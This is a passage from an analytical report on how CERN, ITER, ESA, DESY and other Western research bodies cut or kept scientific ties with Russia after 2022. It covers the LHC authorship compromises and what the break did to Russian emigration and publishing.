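On 7 September Jørgensen visited the reactor and called fusion "a key strategic technology for Europe" (ITER's *A key strategic technology for Europe*). He said the Commission was working on a fusion strategy. Evroux (2026), in *Nuclear fusion*, a briefing for the European Parliament, had expected it to appear in 2026. Two days after the visit, Euronews' *The Russian exception* (2026) described the reliance on Russian expertise and technology as a dilemma for Brussels. Treating fusion as strategic makes it harder for the EU to defend Russia's membership as ordinary science. Andersen explains that the critics in Parliament objected to relying on Russia for a technology that could become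 very important, not to Russian scientists taking part in research in general.

Olena Lapenko of DiXi Group, a Ukrainian energy think tank, makes a harsher criticism. In *The unpeaceful atom* (2026), she calls ITER a "sanctions exception" that gives Russia access to dual-use technology, such as superconducting materials and systems for extreme temperatures. She adds that the institutes involved also work for Russia's defence sector. This is well founded for Rosatom, which helps produce both nuclear and conventional weapons, as RUSI's *Rosatom is a Military Supplier* points out. But Lapenko does not identify any technology that reached a Russian weapon through ITER.

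She also argues that CERN's break with Russia proves that the main obstacle is political will, not law. She accepts that the two bodies have different legal structures, but the comparison is still weaker than she suggests, because CERN could end its agreements with Russia by giving notice and ITER's members cannot do the same before 2042. Her argument is stronger when applied to lesser forms of cooperation. For instance, ITER could have declined to sign the Kurchatov agreement. Under Article 20 of the treaty, no member has to transfer equipment or technology if doing so would break its own export controls, so European governments can already withhold sensitive items. The European Parliament has called for strict enforcement of sanctions at ITER, including the restrictions on buying components.

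The dispute may change from where it stood in September. On 2 December Kovalchuk claimed that Russians would take a number of posts in ITER's management, according to ПРАЙМ's *Россия займет ряд мест в управленческой структуре международного реактора ИТЭР* (2026), a Russian state news report. He said this had been agreed but did not say with whom. ITER's council appoints senior staff and does not need unanimity, so Russia cannot force the appointments through. Kovalchuk, who had welcomed the break with CERN, may prefer ITER because Russia has a vote there.

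### The six bodies compared

| Body | Type of tie | What stopped | What continued | Who decided | How easily it can be reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission (Horizon Europe) | Grants for joint projects | New contracts, payments, and Russian participation case by case | Exchanges for individuals | The Commission, then EU governments through sanctions | With difficulty: EU governments must lift the ban or let it lapse |
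| MIT (Skoltech) | Contract between two universities | The whole programme | Students' research at MIT | MIT's president and senior leaders | With difficulty: needs a new contract and probably a US licence |
| ESA (ExoMars) | Joint space mission | The 2022 launch, then all cooperation on the rover | The International Space Station | ESA's member states | Hardly at all for this mission, since ESA is replacing the Russian parts |
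| Arctic Council | Forum of eight governments | All meetings from March 2022 | Projects without Russia from June 2022, online working groups with Russia from 2024 | The seven other members | Easily: the members have already reversed part of it |
| US government | Federal research and national laboratories | New projects with Russian state institutions | Projects begun before the invasion, the space station and ITER | The White House | Easily on paper: the White House can withdraw its guidance |
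| ITER | Treaty membership | Nothing in Russia's membership | Parts, staff, voting rights and new agreements | No decision: the treaty has no expulsion clause | Nothing to reverse |

### Why the bodies acted differently

Dependence on Russian parts or data explains some of these differences. ITER and the space station needed Russia, and it stayed in both. MIT and the Commission could do without their Russian partners and cut them off within days. But ESA gave up a mission six months from launch, even though it depended on Russia for the rocket and the landing platform. The Arctic states also stopped meeting even though they needed Russian data, but this need may have helped persuade them to resume two years later.

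ESA had the same Russian partner on ExoMars and the space station. It suspended ExoMars, which could wait, but kept cooperating on the station, which could not be paused. Whether a body cuts ties therefore seems to depend less on how badly it needs Russia than on what happens if the work stops for a few years.

Legal difficulty may explain a different set of cases. MIT had a contractual right to leave, and the Commission had no general agreement with Russia to undo. Zaharieva made the same point when she compared Russia with Israel. To suspend even part of Israel's participation in Horizon Europe, the Commission had to rely on particular articles of a treaty. The German research ministry's freeze likewise exempted facilities that Russia had joined by treaty.

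The Arctic Council does not fit this pattern. It rests on a declaration rather than a treaty, so the seven members other than Russia could have left with little legal difficulty, but they only paused their work and later resumed some of it. Even ITER fits only in part. The treaty prevents the EU from withdrawing, but Japan, South Korea and the United States, which have all sanctioned Russia, have been free to withdraw since 2017. None has done so, presumably because they would still owe their share of the construction costs and would lose the reactor. It is also hard to tell whether dependence or law keeps ITER's members in, since members of a project that needs parts from all of them for decades have good reason to make leaving difficult.

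Closeness to military use explains these decisions least well. Cooperation with Russia on ITER continued even though Rosatom helps make Russia's nuclear weapons, while ESA gave up a search for traces of life on Mars, the Commission stopped projects in every field, and the Arctic states stopped taking part in a forum that does not discuss military security. Only MIT's partnership with Skoltech had a long public record of security concerns, and Reif did not cite them. This is roughly what one would expect if most of these bodies were reacting to the invasion itself, as they said, rather than to the risks of particular research.

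Russia's formal status in each arrangement fits the outcomes in the table better than any of the three explanations does. Russia was an outside partner of MIT, of ESA on ExoMars and of the Commission, and all three cut it off. It was a full member of ITER and the Arctic Council and a treaty partner in the space station, and cooperation in those continued or partly resumed. With so few cases, this could be chance. Membership also did not always protect Russia, since the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, expelled it in March 2022 under a clause in its statute that ITER's treaty lacks.

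## How individual Russian scientists were treated

Most of the bodies that cut ties with Russian institutions tried to spare individual scientists as CERN did, by basing restrictions on affiliation rather than nationality. DESY, a large particle physics and X-ray laboratory in Hamburg, applied its restrictions to everyone at Russian and Belarusian institutions "regardless of nationality", according to its *Measures in response to Russian invasion of Ukraine* (2022).

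Particle physicists often work for institutes outside their country of citizenship. CERN's *Users by Institute and Nationality* (2021) lists 329 users from Swiss institutes in 2020, of whom 91 were Swiss. At Russian institutes, 84 of the 1,021 users were not Russian citizens. Those who stayed in their jobs later came under the measures against Russia.

### Four physicists under one rule

Suppose that four physicists were working on the same experiment at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) when Russia invaded Ukraine.

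The first scientist, a Russian citizen employed by a French research institute, kept her access to CERN. Her papers still named her institute, and she could stay on after CERN's agreement with Russia ended in November 2024. DESY's restrictions did not apply to her.

The second physicist, also Russian, works for an institute in Moscow but has lived near Geneva for years. DESY stopped working with him in March 2022, but his existing contract with CERN let him go on working there until 30 November 2024. From early 2023, the experiment's papers no longer named his institute. When the contract ended, he also lost his right to live in the region, unless an employer outside Russia and Belarus had hired him.

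The third is a doctoral student in Russia who had a CERN contract before the Council stopped new ones in late March 2022, so she could work on her thesis until November 2024 and then use the data for another year. A classmate who started in autumn 2022 could not get a contract. CERN also restricted Russian students' access to its summer schools. Several contributors to *Beyond a Year of Sanctions in Science* by Albrecht, Ali and colleagues (2023), a collection of essays mostly by critics of the sanctions, thought this especially short-sighted.

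The fourth works for the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR) in Dubna. He can keep extending his contract until January 2030, but a new colleague cannot get one.

For the student and the JINR physicist, the date of their first contract mattered as much as their employer. CERN mostly protected people already working with it and shut out younger scientists, who had the least influence over what their institutes did or said.

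### How many people the break affected at CERN

Published figures for Russian scientists at CERN range from about 1,000 to fewer than 350:

- At the end of 2021, CERN (2022) counted 971 users at 23 Russian institutes. This fits the usual figure of about 1,000 at the start of the war.
- At the end of 2022, CERN (2023) counted 873.
- In August 2023 there were about 850 from Russia and Belarus together, according to the confidential figures that The Geneva Observer obtained.
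- In December 2023 there were about 500, the same newspaper reports, and a third of them lived permanently in the Geneva area.
- In September 2024 a CERN spokesman gave a figure of "less than 500", according to an AFP report in The Moscow Times (2024).
- On 29 November 2024, the day before the agreement ended, fewer than 350 remained, according to blue News' *Cern ends collaboration with institutes from Russia and Belarus* (2024).
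- At the end of 2024, CERN (2025) no longer listed Russia but counted 305 users from JINR.

The Geneva Observer writes that the number had "dwindled" to about 500 by December 2023. That would mean some 350 people left in four months, after a fall of only about 120 in the previous 20 months. It seems more likely that CERN had changed whom it counted. Its figures for 2021 and 2022 do not list JINR separately, so the Russian totals probably included JINR's staff. The Council's decision of December 2023 did not cover JINR, which gave CERN a reason to stop counting them. Subtracting these 300 to 350 people from 850 gives roughly the 500 that the newspaper reported.

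If this is right, few people had left by December 2023, and about three times as many scientists stayed involved with CERN through the agreement with JINR as through new jobs, which only about 90 found. The fall during 2024 seems more likely to be real, though CERN's spokespeople gave only upper limits.

Andrei Seryakov, a physicist from St Petersburg who worked at CERN for ten years, gave higher numbers in T-invariant's *Kovalchuk proposes that our scientists become a dish on the table* (2024). He said about 400 people from Dubna could stay and 800 others could not. The total is more than CERN counted in any of these years, so he may have included people who were not registered users.

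A CERN spokesperson told Chemistry World that most of the people affected did not live near Geneva. They analysed data at their institutes in Russia and travelled to CERN when they were needed for the experiment. T-invariant's *Political particle accelerator* puts the number who worked permanently at CERN at about 200 out of 500. Mikhail Kovalchuk of the Kurchatov Institute had promised Putin that the physicists would return, but Seryakov said they were "not returning to Russia" because most of them already worked there. They lost access to the data and their computer accounts.

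### Finding new employers

The physicists who lived near Geneva had to find a new employer or leave, because their residence permits would end with their CERN contracts. Many had families with them.

Each LHC experiment is a partnership of institutes from many countries, so a physicist could move from a Russian institute to, say, a German one in the same partnership and keep looking after the same part of the detector. Physics Today reported that colleagues at CERN and on the experiments began looking for such posts soon after the invasion. A CERN spokesman told The Geneva Observer that the laboratory helped, but that most of the effort came from the physicists themselves. In late December 2023, about 20 scientists who might not want to return to Russia were still looking for posts.

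By the end of November 2024, about 90 people had found employers in Europe or the United States and could stay at CERN. A much smaller number were still looking for jobs outside Russia. If most of the 90 lived near Geneva, roughly half of the residents found a way to stay.

CERN gave priority to scientists who were essential for running the accelerator or the experiments. Its managers had put 55 people in this group in August 2023. It is unclear how many of the 55 were among the 90, and some may have worked for JINR and so not needed a new employer. Joachim Mnich, CERN's research director, told Physics Today that the laboratory had also identified "a few dozen" scientists who could not return to Russia or did not want to for personal reasons. Some had signed statements against the Russian government. He said going back "would have been a personal tragedy" for a few of them.

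Scientists who found no new employer left on the same terms as anyone else who leaves an experiment, and their names would stay on its papers for a year. About 100 doctoral students kept access to CERN's data for a year to finish their theses, and Mnich said CERN would see whether it could extend this for those who needed longer. The arrangement helped students who were nearly done, but not people who wanted to start a doctorate.

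### Private contact and joint papers

In early March 2022, Peter-André Alt, then president of the German Rectors' Conference (HRK), took a generous view of what individual German and Russian scientists could still do together. He urged German academics to keep talking to Russian colleagues and to explain the sanctions to them, Science|Business reported. They could also continue to do research together privately, as long as it was not part of a funded joint project. "Joint papers are possible, definitely," he said. "We don't want to practice censorship."

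He took a similar view of Russians already in Germany. Universities had no plans to expel Russian students, and he thought doctoral students should continue their research, but he called the future of exchange programmes a "complex question". Similarly, under its *Resolutions of March 16, 2022* (2022), the University of Potsdam kept its Russian exchange students enrolled and continued to pay scholarships to those already there, but agreed to no new joint doctorates with Russian universities.

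The German Research Foundation (DFG) later advised researchers it funded, and those at institutions it funded, not to publish new work with co-authors at Russian institutions, Research Professional News reported. They could still publish if they had finished the research or the paper before the invasion. The DFG did not monitor compliance and said there was "no punishment" for ignoring the advice. HRK indicated that it supported the advice, even though its president had said that joint papers were possible.

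The DFG also said that the advice and its other restrictions would stay in place until "the termination of the war by the Russian leadership". When it first announced the freeze, it had not said how long the restrictions would last.

Good scientific practice requires a paper to name everyone who contributed substantially to it. Georg Düchs of the German Physical Society told Research Professional News that it did not seem right to give a platform to institutes closely linked to a state that had invaded its neighbour, but that leaving out a contributor would also be unethical. The cut-off date caused another problem. Allen Caldwell, a spokesperson for the AWAKE experiment at CERN, pointed out that anyone who helps build an apparatus contributes to every later experiment done with it. AWAKE did not change its author lists.

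Other funders, including the Czech education ministry, had no general rule. UK Research and Innovation, the main British public funder, said it would look at problems case by case.

DESY was much stricter. In early March 2022 it told users of PETRA, its X-ray source, that people from Russian or Belarusian institutes, whatever their nationality, could no longer take part in experiments there, even remotely. *DESY facilities restrict access to state institutions in Russia and Belarus*, a notice from the Swedish university KTH, adds that these users could not write papers with DESY staff either. Under its full rules of 15 March, DESY also suspended publication of finished joint papers, which the DFG would have allowed.

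DESY's strictest rules covered conferences. It invited no speakers from Russian or Belarusian institutes to its own events, and its staff could not take part, even online, in any conference that had announced such a speaker. A DESY physicist would have had to skip a meeting in Italy if one speaker on the programme came from a Moscow institute. The ban on attendance restricted the laboratory's own staff at least as much as it restricted Russians.

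According to DESY, its director, Helmut Dosch, said the measures were aimed at institutions but that it hurt him "deep in my soul" that they also affected peace-loving scientists. In a later statement, *Ukraine war*, DESY promised to stay in contact with Russian scientists "on an individual basis", but the rules of March 2022 allowed little more than conversation and e-mail.

### The authorship dispute at the Large Hadron Collider

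Bans on joint papers caused the most trouble at the LHC. *A Science4Peace initiative* (Ali, Barone and colleagues, 2024) says the four main LHC collaborations have up to 4,000 scientists each. Each collaboration normally publishes as a whole, and its papers list every member who qualifies as an author, with their institute. If some members refuse to appear next to a Russian institute, or their employers forbid it, the dispute holds up every paper.

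The theorist John Ellis writes in the collection by Albrecht and colleagues that some CERN member states forbade their scientists to publish with people from Russian institutions. Other physicists had their own objections to such joint papers. From March 2022 the four large LHC experiments put their papers on hold, and by that summer researchers at one of them, ATLAS, estimated that dozens were waiting, according to Research Professional News. After several months the experiments began issuing papers without author lists. This made the results public but gave nobody formal credit, which matters most to young physicists applying for jobs.

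The collaborations took almost a year to agree. Natasa Raicevic, a physicist from Montenegro who works on the CMS experiment, recalled "many rounds of secret voting". The four collaborations' boards eventually voted on three options, and Option C got the most support. *Author list in publications* (Parsamyan and Tessarotto, 2023) reproduces the slides that Mnich used in February 2023 to explain it. CERN's managers backed the option and wanted all the laboratory's experiments to adopt something similar.

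Option C worked like this:

- Authors from Russian and Belarusian institutes and from JINR kept their names on the paper, together with their ORCID identifiers. An ORCID identifier is a personal number that leads to an online profile, where researchers can list their employers if they wish.
- In place of the institute's name, the paper carried the phrase "Affiliated with an institute covered by a cooperation agreement with CERN". For JINR, "an international laboratory" replaced "an institute".
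- The paper did not thank Russian or Belarusian funding agencies, or JINR.
- The journal received the full list of institutes in a form that it did not publish.
- If an institute or funder asked, the experiment would certify its contribution to the work.

At COMPASS, an older experiment at CERN, the proposal would list authors from the Lebedev Physical Institute in Moscow and Tomsk Polytechnic University under the same phrase. Any physicist could tell that the phrase referred to Russian institutes, because institutes in other countries with CERN cooperation agreements, such as Canada and China, were still listed by name.

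Under this compromise, Russian physicists kept their personal credit, and their institutes could still use the private list and the certificate to prove to a ministry what they had done. The institutes lost public recognition, and other authors' names no longer appeared next to those of institutes whose leaders had supported the invasion.

An anonymous Russian scientist complained in the collection by Albrecht and colleagues that Option C put Russian physicists in "a special cage". They still had to pay the same fees and do the same service work as other authors, and some refused to sign papers on these terms.

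Some Ukrainian scientists wanted a much tougher rule. *An open letter from scientists of Ukraine and diaspora* (2023), published in the same month as Mnich's slides, called for scientists from Russian research centres to be excluded entirely from publications, conferences and research programmes. It also called for a ban on acknowledgements of Russian state grants, because these "legitimize the regime". Option C met this last demand. The letter compared its proposal to the ban on Olympic athletes competing under the Russian flag, but that comparison fits Option C better, because athletes could still compete without the flag.

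### Belle II and the Polish objection

Belle II, a particle physics experiment in Japan with more than 1,100 researchers, including both Ukrainians and Russians, had chosen a different approach much earlier. On 8 June 2022 its institutional board decided that its papers would list every author by name only and no longer mention anyone's institute, country or funder.

Belle II explained that members in some countries, Ukraine in particular, could not appear on papers with Russian institutes or funding agencies. It also argued that excluding authors for non-scientific reasons would damage the work's credibility. Board chair Boštjan Golob told Research Professional News that the change came from the "ethical reservations" of some researchers, not from funders' restrictions.

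This treated all the authors equally, but it also disadvantaged them all, because universities use papers that carry their name as evidence of their work and funders commonly expect researchers to acknowledge grants. Serhii Nazarovets, who studies scientific publishing at a university in Kyiv, asked why other scientists should suffer "because of the guilt of the Russians". Caldwell doubted that the solution would last, because institutions would insist on being named.

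Poland's science ministry formally raised this kind of objection, saying that Belle II's policy broke the ministry's funding rules, Research Professional News reported. The objection threatened to delay papers from other experiments that were still looking for a solution, including several at CERN. One government could thus obstruct an arrangement among more than 120 institutions in 26 countries, even though the dispute was about Russia.

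Belle II revised its policy on 20 October 2022. Papers would still leave out institutes and countries but would identify authors by their ORCID numbers. They would also thank funders again, with a note that the detector dated from before March 2019 and that thanking funders did not mean endorsing any statement by a funder or government. This wording allowed Belle II to acknowledge Russian money from before the invasion. The change may also have addressed part of Poland's complaint, though Belle II did not say whether the complaint had prompted it.

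Ellis had wanted the LHC experiments to use ORCID identifiers for everyone, as Belle II did, but they rejected the idea. The approach they chose instead was less fair to Russian physicists but probably easier to carry out, because it affected only a small share of authors and gave other governments no reason to object on behalf of their own institutes. According to Ali and colleagues, some collaborations outside CERN continued to list all institutes as usual, including Muon g-2 in the United States and Daya Bay in China.

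Other laboratories made their own rules. The European Synchrotron Radiation Facility, an X-ray source in France, banned joint papers with authors from Russian institutions. The European XFEL put such papers through a special review.

### Conferences and the physics union

The International Union of Pure and Applied Physics (IUPAP), which sponsors many conferences, took the opposite view from DESY. IUPAP (2024) called it "inappropriate" in a resolution to bar any scientist from scientific activity. It saw no reason to exclude Russians as long as their work met the ethical standards of science and did not, for example, contribute to weapons. The organisers of a large physics conference were still displaying the resolution two years into the war.

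In July 2022 IUPAP's general assembly also approved a substitute affiliation. Scientists who feel excluded from a conference because of their employer or country can apply to IUPAP, through the organisers, to attend that one event under its name. IUPAP's president, Michel Spiro, and secretary-general, Jens Vigen, wrote that a conference that rejected the arrangement should not have IUPAP's support.

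IUPAP (2022) asks applicants to confirm on the request form that they are "not actively supporting war" and are committed to democratic principles for resolving disagreements. Unlike CERN and DESY, IUPAP took account of a scientist's own conduct. The test is easy to pass, since even someone who privately approves of the invasion could sign honestly. But giving a foreign organisation a signed declaration about the war could be risky for a physicist living in Russia.

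Dmitry Kazakov, a physicist in Dubna, writes in the collection by Albrecht and colleagues that the Russian authorities who pay for conference trips do not accept the IUPAP affiliation. Russian physicists also had to apply for visas months ahead, fly through Istanbul or an Arab country at at least twice the usual price, and find a way to pay the conference fee without a bank card that worked abroad.

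### Where the distinction failed

Keeping contact with individuals while cutting off their institutions is easiest when people can work without their institutions. A theorist in Moscow can write a paper with a colleague in London by e-mail, if the London employer allows it. Ali and colleagues note that such projects in theoretical physics continued. An experimental physicist needs detector data, and at CERN access to most of it depends on belonging to an institute. The LHC experiments publish only part of their data for anyone to use, though physicists have written some papers from it.

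Opponents of the war who worked for Russian state institutes therefore lost their access just as its supporters did. Changing jobs within Russia would rarely have helped them. The anonymous Russian scientist called CERN's claim that it was acting only against institutions "hypocrisy", pointing out that CERN had posts for fewer than a tenth of the people from Russian and Belarusian institutes and that family or health reasons kept many others from leaving Russia.

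Seryakov's career shows how little the affiliation rule could help a dissenter. T-invariant reports that St Petersburg State University, whose rector had backed the invasion, did not renew his contract in January 2024 because he opposed the war. He says the university told him it had no new positions for him. A physicist who lost a job at such a university could become acceptable to CERN only by finding an employer in another country.

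Scientists who were in danger if they went home got some help. Ellis had warned in 2023 that they might face retribution or conscription, and CERN's managers took such risks into account when helping people look for jobs. This was humane, but the rule didn't require it. Even a physicist who had signed the open letter against the war could stay in Geneva only if a university had a vacancy and the money to fill it.

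Critics proposed ways to close this gap. The anonymous Russian scientist wanted CERN to create a status for people without an institute that would at least let them use data and computers. T-invariant reported that another group had drafted a plan for a neutral "international laboratory" that could employ or sponsor Russian physicists, with offices in countries such as Armenia, Turkey and South Africa. Some physicists thought JINR could fill this role, but CERN was refusing it new contracts and Kovalchuk had forbidden his staff to join it. A personal status would have been closer to what CERN said it wanted, but it would also have forced CERN either to admit everyone, undoing much of the break, or to judge who deserved the status.

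Authorship was easier to fix. Mnich held that physicists who went back to Russian institutes should be treated like anyone else who leaves an experiment. Seryakov objected that they had not chosen to leave. He expects other physicists to publish papers for decades from data he and his Russian colleagues helped record, without listing them as authors. Altmann and colleagues report, without giving a number, that many of those who had to leave would refuse to return even if CERN lifted its measures.

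Seryakov has a good point. A one-year limit is reasonable for people who move on to other work, but less reasonable for those the Council removed because of their employers. The experiments could have kept these physicists as authors on all papers based on data from before December 2024. This would not have given their institutes public recognition, because Option C already separated the authors from their institutes.

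## What the break changed in Russian science, Western projects and the war

Since the invasion, Russia has lost researchers and now publishes far fewer papers in international journals, and a smaller share of its joint work is with Western partners. It is unclear how much of this the break caused, because trade sanctions, travel barriers, repression and emigration all hit Russian science at about the same time. CERN's losses look manageable. There is no good evidence that the break put pressure on the Russian state, but no evidence rules it out.

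### Emigration

*Frontlines and faultlines* (Ding, 2026) draws on about 1.5 million papers linked to Russian institutions between 2000 and 2023, collected from OpenAlex, a free index of scholarly work. The addresses on the papers show when an author moved to another country.

Ding analysed the departures with an interrupted time series, which fits a trend line to the yearly numbers before an event and measures how far the later numbers differ from it. For each event, the method estimates an immediate jump and a change in the slope afterwards. Ding applied it to the start of the conflict in 2014 and the full-scale invasion in 2022. Ding did not use a comparison country, so the estimates for 2022 include the effects of everything else that changed in Russia at the time.

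Departures from Russia did not jump significantly after 2014, but their yearly increase grew by about 700 people. In 2022 departures jumped by about 3,294, and the yearly increase grew by another 2,929.

The direction of these results is more reliable than their size. The data cover only two years after the invasion, and the model estimates two quantities from them, so it would fit any values for those years exactly. The second estimate is only the change from 2022 to 2023 compared with the earlier trend, so it cannot show whether departures kept accelerating.

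The estimates also conflict with Ding's own count. Put into the paper's equation, they imply that departures in 2023 were about 9,150 above the earlier trend, but Ding counts only "over 5,500" departures from Russia in total that year. The model may be based on a broader count.

Ding's sample is also limited to people who had published before 2014, so it leaves out scientists who started later and may have been more willing to move. It is unclear whom in the sample Ding counted as having left. Under the paper's formal definition, scholars have departed only if none of their papers from 2014 on has a Russian address. This would exclude a chemist who published from Moscow until 2021 and from Munich in 2023. Elsewhere, Ding describes counting scholars as departed once they have cut all links with Russian institutions, which would include the chemist.

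Ding also found that the number of scholars publishing from Russia fell by more than 60,000 between 2021 and 2023. The drop is several times larger than any estimate of emigration, so most of these people probably stayed in Russia and stopped publishing in places OpenAlex covers, some because they retired.

*The impact of Russia-Ukraine conflict on international migration of Russian‐affiliated researchers* (Lovakov, 2025) reached a similar conclusion about emigration with a simpler method and a different database, Scopus. Lovakov counted researchers as having moved when the country listed most often on their papers changed. He found that Russia had a net loss of about 0.8 per cent of its active researchers a year from 2022 to 2024, or a little over 2 per cent in three years. Physics and astronomy, computer science and mathematics were among the fields that lost most. Before the war, arrivals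 and departures had been roughly in balance, according to *Brain Drain and Brain Gain in Russia* (Subbotin and Aref, 2020), which covered the years up to 2020.

A loss of 2 per cent matters more if it is concentrated in a few places. Orlova cites estimates of 6,000 to 10,000 departures and considers the effect insignificant nationally, but she writes that in some laboratories at top universities about 30 per cent of the staff have changed affiliation. She also reports that a significant number of emigrants have returned to Russia, because academic jobs in the West are scarce and Russians face long security checks and visa restrictions.

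Visas seem to have affected where people went. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Haemorrhaging brains* (2024) reports that moves to Britain, France and the United States fell by over 20 per cent after the war began, while moves to Israel rose by 175 per cent. Moves to former Soviet republics that Russians can enter without a visa also grew. In Lovakov's data, which run to 2024, most emigrants still went to Germany, the United States and Switzerland.

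Ding also found that, after moving to most host countries, Russian emigrants were less often the first or last author of a paper and more often in the middle of the list. In many fields, the first author does most of the work and the last author leads the group. Emigrants' roles changed little in Switzerland, China, Spain and India, and they led slightly more often in Hungary and Turkey.

Ding suggests that sanctions, politics and a lack of support programmes held the Russians back. Another, more ordinary explanation is that a scientist who ran a laboratory in Novosibirsk will usually stop being the last author after joining someone else's in Boston. Sanctions can't be the whole reason, because Ukrainian emigrants also moved towards the middle of the author list in most of the large host countries, even though many of these countries had set up fellowships for them.

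### Fewer papers and fewer Western partners

Russian researchers published 6,265 papers in journals indexed by the Web of Science database in January 2022 and 3,282 in January 2024. The share of Russian papers with a foreign co-author stayed at around 40 per cent, however, so Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Is collaboration with Russia really declining?*, dispute that foreign scientists have abandoned their Russian colleagues. They attribute the fall in output mainly to domestic causes, such as cutbacks, repression and emigration.

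A steady share of joint papers does not rule out damage from the break. If the total number of papers almost halves and the share stays the same, the number of joint papers almost halves too. The share would also hold steady if losing foreign partners, equipment and journals damaged all Russian research equally.

Some of the decline may also reflect where Russians choose to publish. Clarivate, which runs Web of Science, stopped doing business in Russia in March 2022, and Russian institutions lost access to the database that May, according to Orlova. Researchers there may then have had less reason to care whether a journal was in it. But this can't explain the whole decline. *The influence of geopolitics on research activity and international collaboration in science* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2024), the longer study behind their article, found that Russian output in 30 Russian journals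 in the database fell by 25 per cent between 2022 and 2023.

The West's share of Russian scholars' international collaborations was already shrinking before the invasion. Ding found that, among scholars who stayed in Russia, Western and Northern Europe's share fell from 40.7 per cent in 2013 to 35.0 per cent in 2021, and then to 30.0 per cent in 2023. It fell by about 0.7 percentage points a year before the invasion and 2.5 points a year after it. North America's share had fallen from 18.4 to 13.3 per cent by 2021. East and South-East Asia's share rose from 5.5 per cent in 2013 to 12.6 per cent in 2023, and West and Central Asia's rose from 2.4 to 6.6 per cent.

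*The relative intensity of bilateral and multilateral co-authorship with Russia since 1995* (Engels and Rousseau, 2025) separates Russia's papers with one other country from those involving several countries. It measures relative intensity, which compares how often two countries publish together with how often one would expect given how much each publishes. In data up to 2024, the intensity of Russia's two-country work was falling rapidly with Germany, Bulgaria and Ukraine and rising rapidly with China. For papers involving several countries, it was also mostly falling, but more gradually. This roughly fits the German freeze, which stopped joint projects between German and Russian groups but could not remove Russians from projects run elsewhere.

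Hladchenko (2026), in *Bilateral and multilateral international scientific collaboration of EU member states*, found that in 2024 the intensity of multi-country work with Russia was still above the expected level for the older EU members, and about 2.5 times that level for the 13 countries that have joined the EU since 2004. She attributes this partly to Russians who remain in multi-country projects without EU money. But relative intensity can stay high while the number of papers collapses, because the expected level falls along with Russia's total output.

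The publication data for particle physics, which appear to show the sharpest break of any field, are misleading. Zhang and colleagues ranked countries by the number of papers they published with CERN. Russia had always ranked between fifth and seventh, but fell to eighth in 2022 and to 16th in the incomplete figures for 2023. They took this as a sign that collaboration had collapsed. But the large experiments held back their papers in 2022, and from early 2023 they replaced the names of Russian institutes with a phrase that did not mention Russia. A database that assigns papers to countries by the authors' addresses would miss many of the Russians on those papers.

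In the same study, Russia's joint papers in particle physics with China and India also fell sharply, although neither country had cut ties. Physicists from all three countries often appear on the same CERN papers, so removing the Russian addresses would lower all these figures at once. CERN had stopped accepting new people from Russian institutes, so some of the fall was surely real, but the figures don't show how much.

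A broader measure shows a smaller change. *Evolution of bilateral and multilateral collaboration of EU-14 countries across disciplines, 2010-2024* (2026) covers nine of the older EU members. It estimates that their rate of multi-country collaboration with Russia in physics and astronomy fell from 16.9 per cent in 2021 to 14.8 per cent in 2024. The rate rose slightly in medicine and in the social sciences and humanities. These estimates come from a statistical model and vary widely between countries.

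### Separating the break from its surroundings

None of these studies has data from after 2024, and CERN's agreement with Russia ended on 30 November of that year. Papers often appear a year or more after the work, so the effects of the final break at CERN will show up mainly in papers from 2025 onwards. Ding's collaboration figures would miss most of these effects even with later data, because they leave out papers with more than 100 authors.

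The larger problem is that institutional bans coincided with other shocks. Suppose a Russian chemist published three papers with German colleagues in 2021 and none in 2023. The German funder may have stopped the project, or the chemist may have been unable to buy reagents, get a visa or pay a conference fee. Either side may also have decided not to continue. The database shows the same drop in every case. Ding therefore warns against treating the findings as definitive causal effects.

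The proportion of conference papers with an author from a Russian institution fell by 40 per cent in 2022, according to Science|Business' *Russian researchers disappear from academic conferences as isolation bites*. Zhang and colleagues name visas and difficulties paying fees as causes, but also a Russian funding programme launched in 2021 that counts only journal articles.

In a survey of Russian scientists reported in CISRus' *Confrontation or Obscurity?* (2024), almost a quarter said that the end or suspension of international cooperation had not affected them at all, and nearly another quarter said the effect was insignificant. Respondents felt most the loss of modern equipment, chemicals, software and services, which economic sanctions had caused. This suggests that the sanctions hurt many scientists more than the break between institutions did, though the survey may exaggerate the difference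 because its sample leaned towards the natural sciences, where such supplies matter more.

Economists are a useful comparison because they do not need reagents or accelerators. *The academic cost of international conflict* (Sánchez Bachiller, 2025) compared economists at Russian institutions with similar economists elsewhere, before and after the invasion. The Russian group published 9.4 per cent fewer journal papers than otherwise expected, but did not produce less work overall. The gap was larger for English-language journals. Editors may have become less welcoming, or Russian economists may have stopped trying to publish there.

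He also compared older papers by economists in Russia with others from the same journal issues. Citations of the Russian papers fell by 6 per cent on average, mostly because other authors in Russia cited them less. Foreign economists do not seem to have boycotted these papers on a large scale.

An earlier case shows that joint papers can fall without a general break between institutions. In *Geo-political conflicts, economic sanctions and international knowledge flows*, Makkonen and Mitze (2021) estimate that the sanctions the EU and Russia imposed on each other from 2014 reduced joint papers by between 15 and 70 per cent, depending on the sector and the comparison group. In 2014 CERN also extended its ties with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR) in Dubna by exchanging observer status. Some of the fall in joint papers since 2022 would therefore probably have happened even if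 every laboratory had kept its agreements.

### Costs for CERN and other Western projects

CERN and its partners have to replace two contributions that Russia had planned. Joachim Mnich, CERN's research director, told Physics Today that Russia would have contributed 2.3 million Swiss francs a year for maintaining and running the experiments, and 50 million francs over time for upgrades to the accelerator and the experiments. The upgrade contribution, which would have come as equipment and work, is the more serious loss because it equals almost 22 years of Russia's yearly payments. Replacements may also cost more than the original parts if a new team has to design them from scratch.

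These sums leave out the time physicists spent handing over the Russian teams' work. At ATLAS, one of the large experiments, Russian institutes had helped design, build and run the detector and analyse its data. A Russian physicist told The Insider that CERN's work would weaken in the areas these teams had covered. CERN's managers thought most of the transfers had succeeded, and neither side has named a result the experiments failed to get because the Russians left. Such losses would be hard to spot, since nobody can list the analyses a missing group would have done.

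European physicists also lose access to future Russian projects. In the collection by Albrecht and colleagues, Sasha Glazov, the Hamburg physicist from Dubna, gives the example of JINR's new collider, NICA. The break did more damage elsewhere than at CERN. The European Mars rover will launch six years late, and climate scientists risked permanent gaps in their permafrost measurements.

The West has also lost much of its academic insight into Russia. For governments trying to understand a hostile state, this may be a greater loss than 50 million francs' worth of accelerator parts. Orlova reports that almost all joint sociological, geographical and anthropological expeditions in Russia that had Western funding have ended. By 2023–24, leading Russian universities had closed or suspended more than 90 per cent of their dual degrees with universities in Western Europe and the United States, most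 of them in economics, law and international relations.

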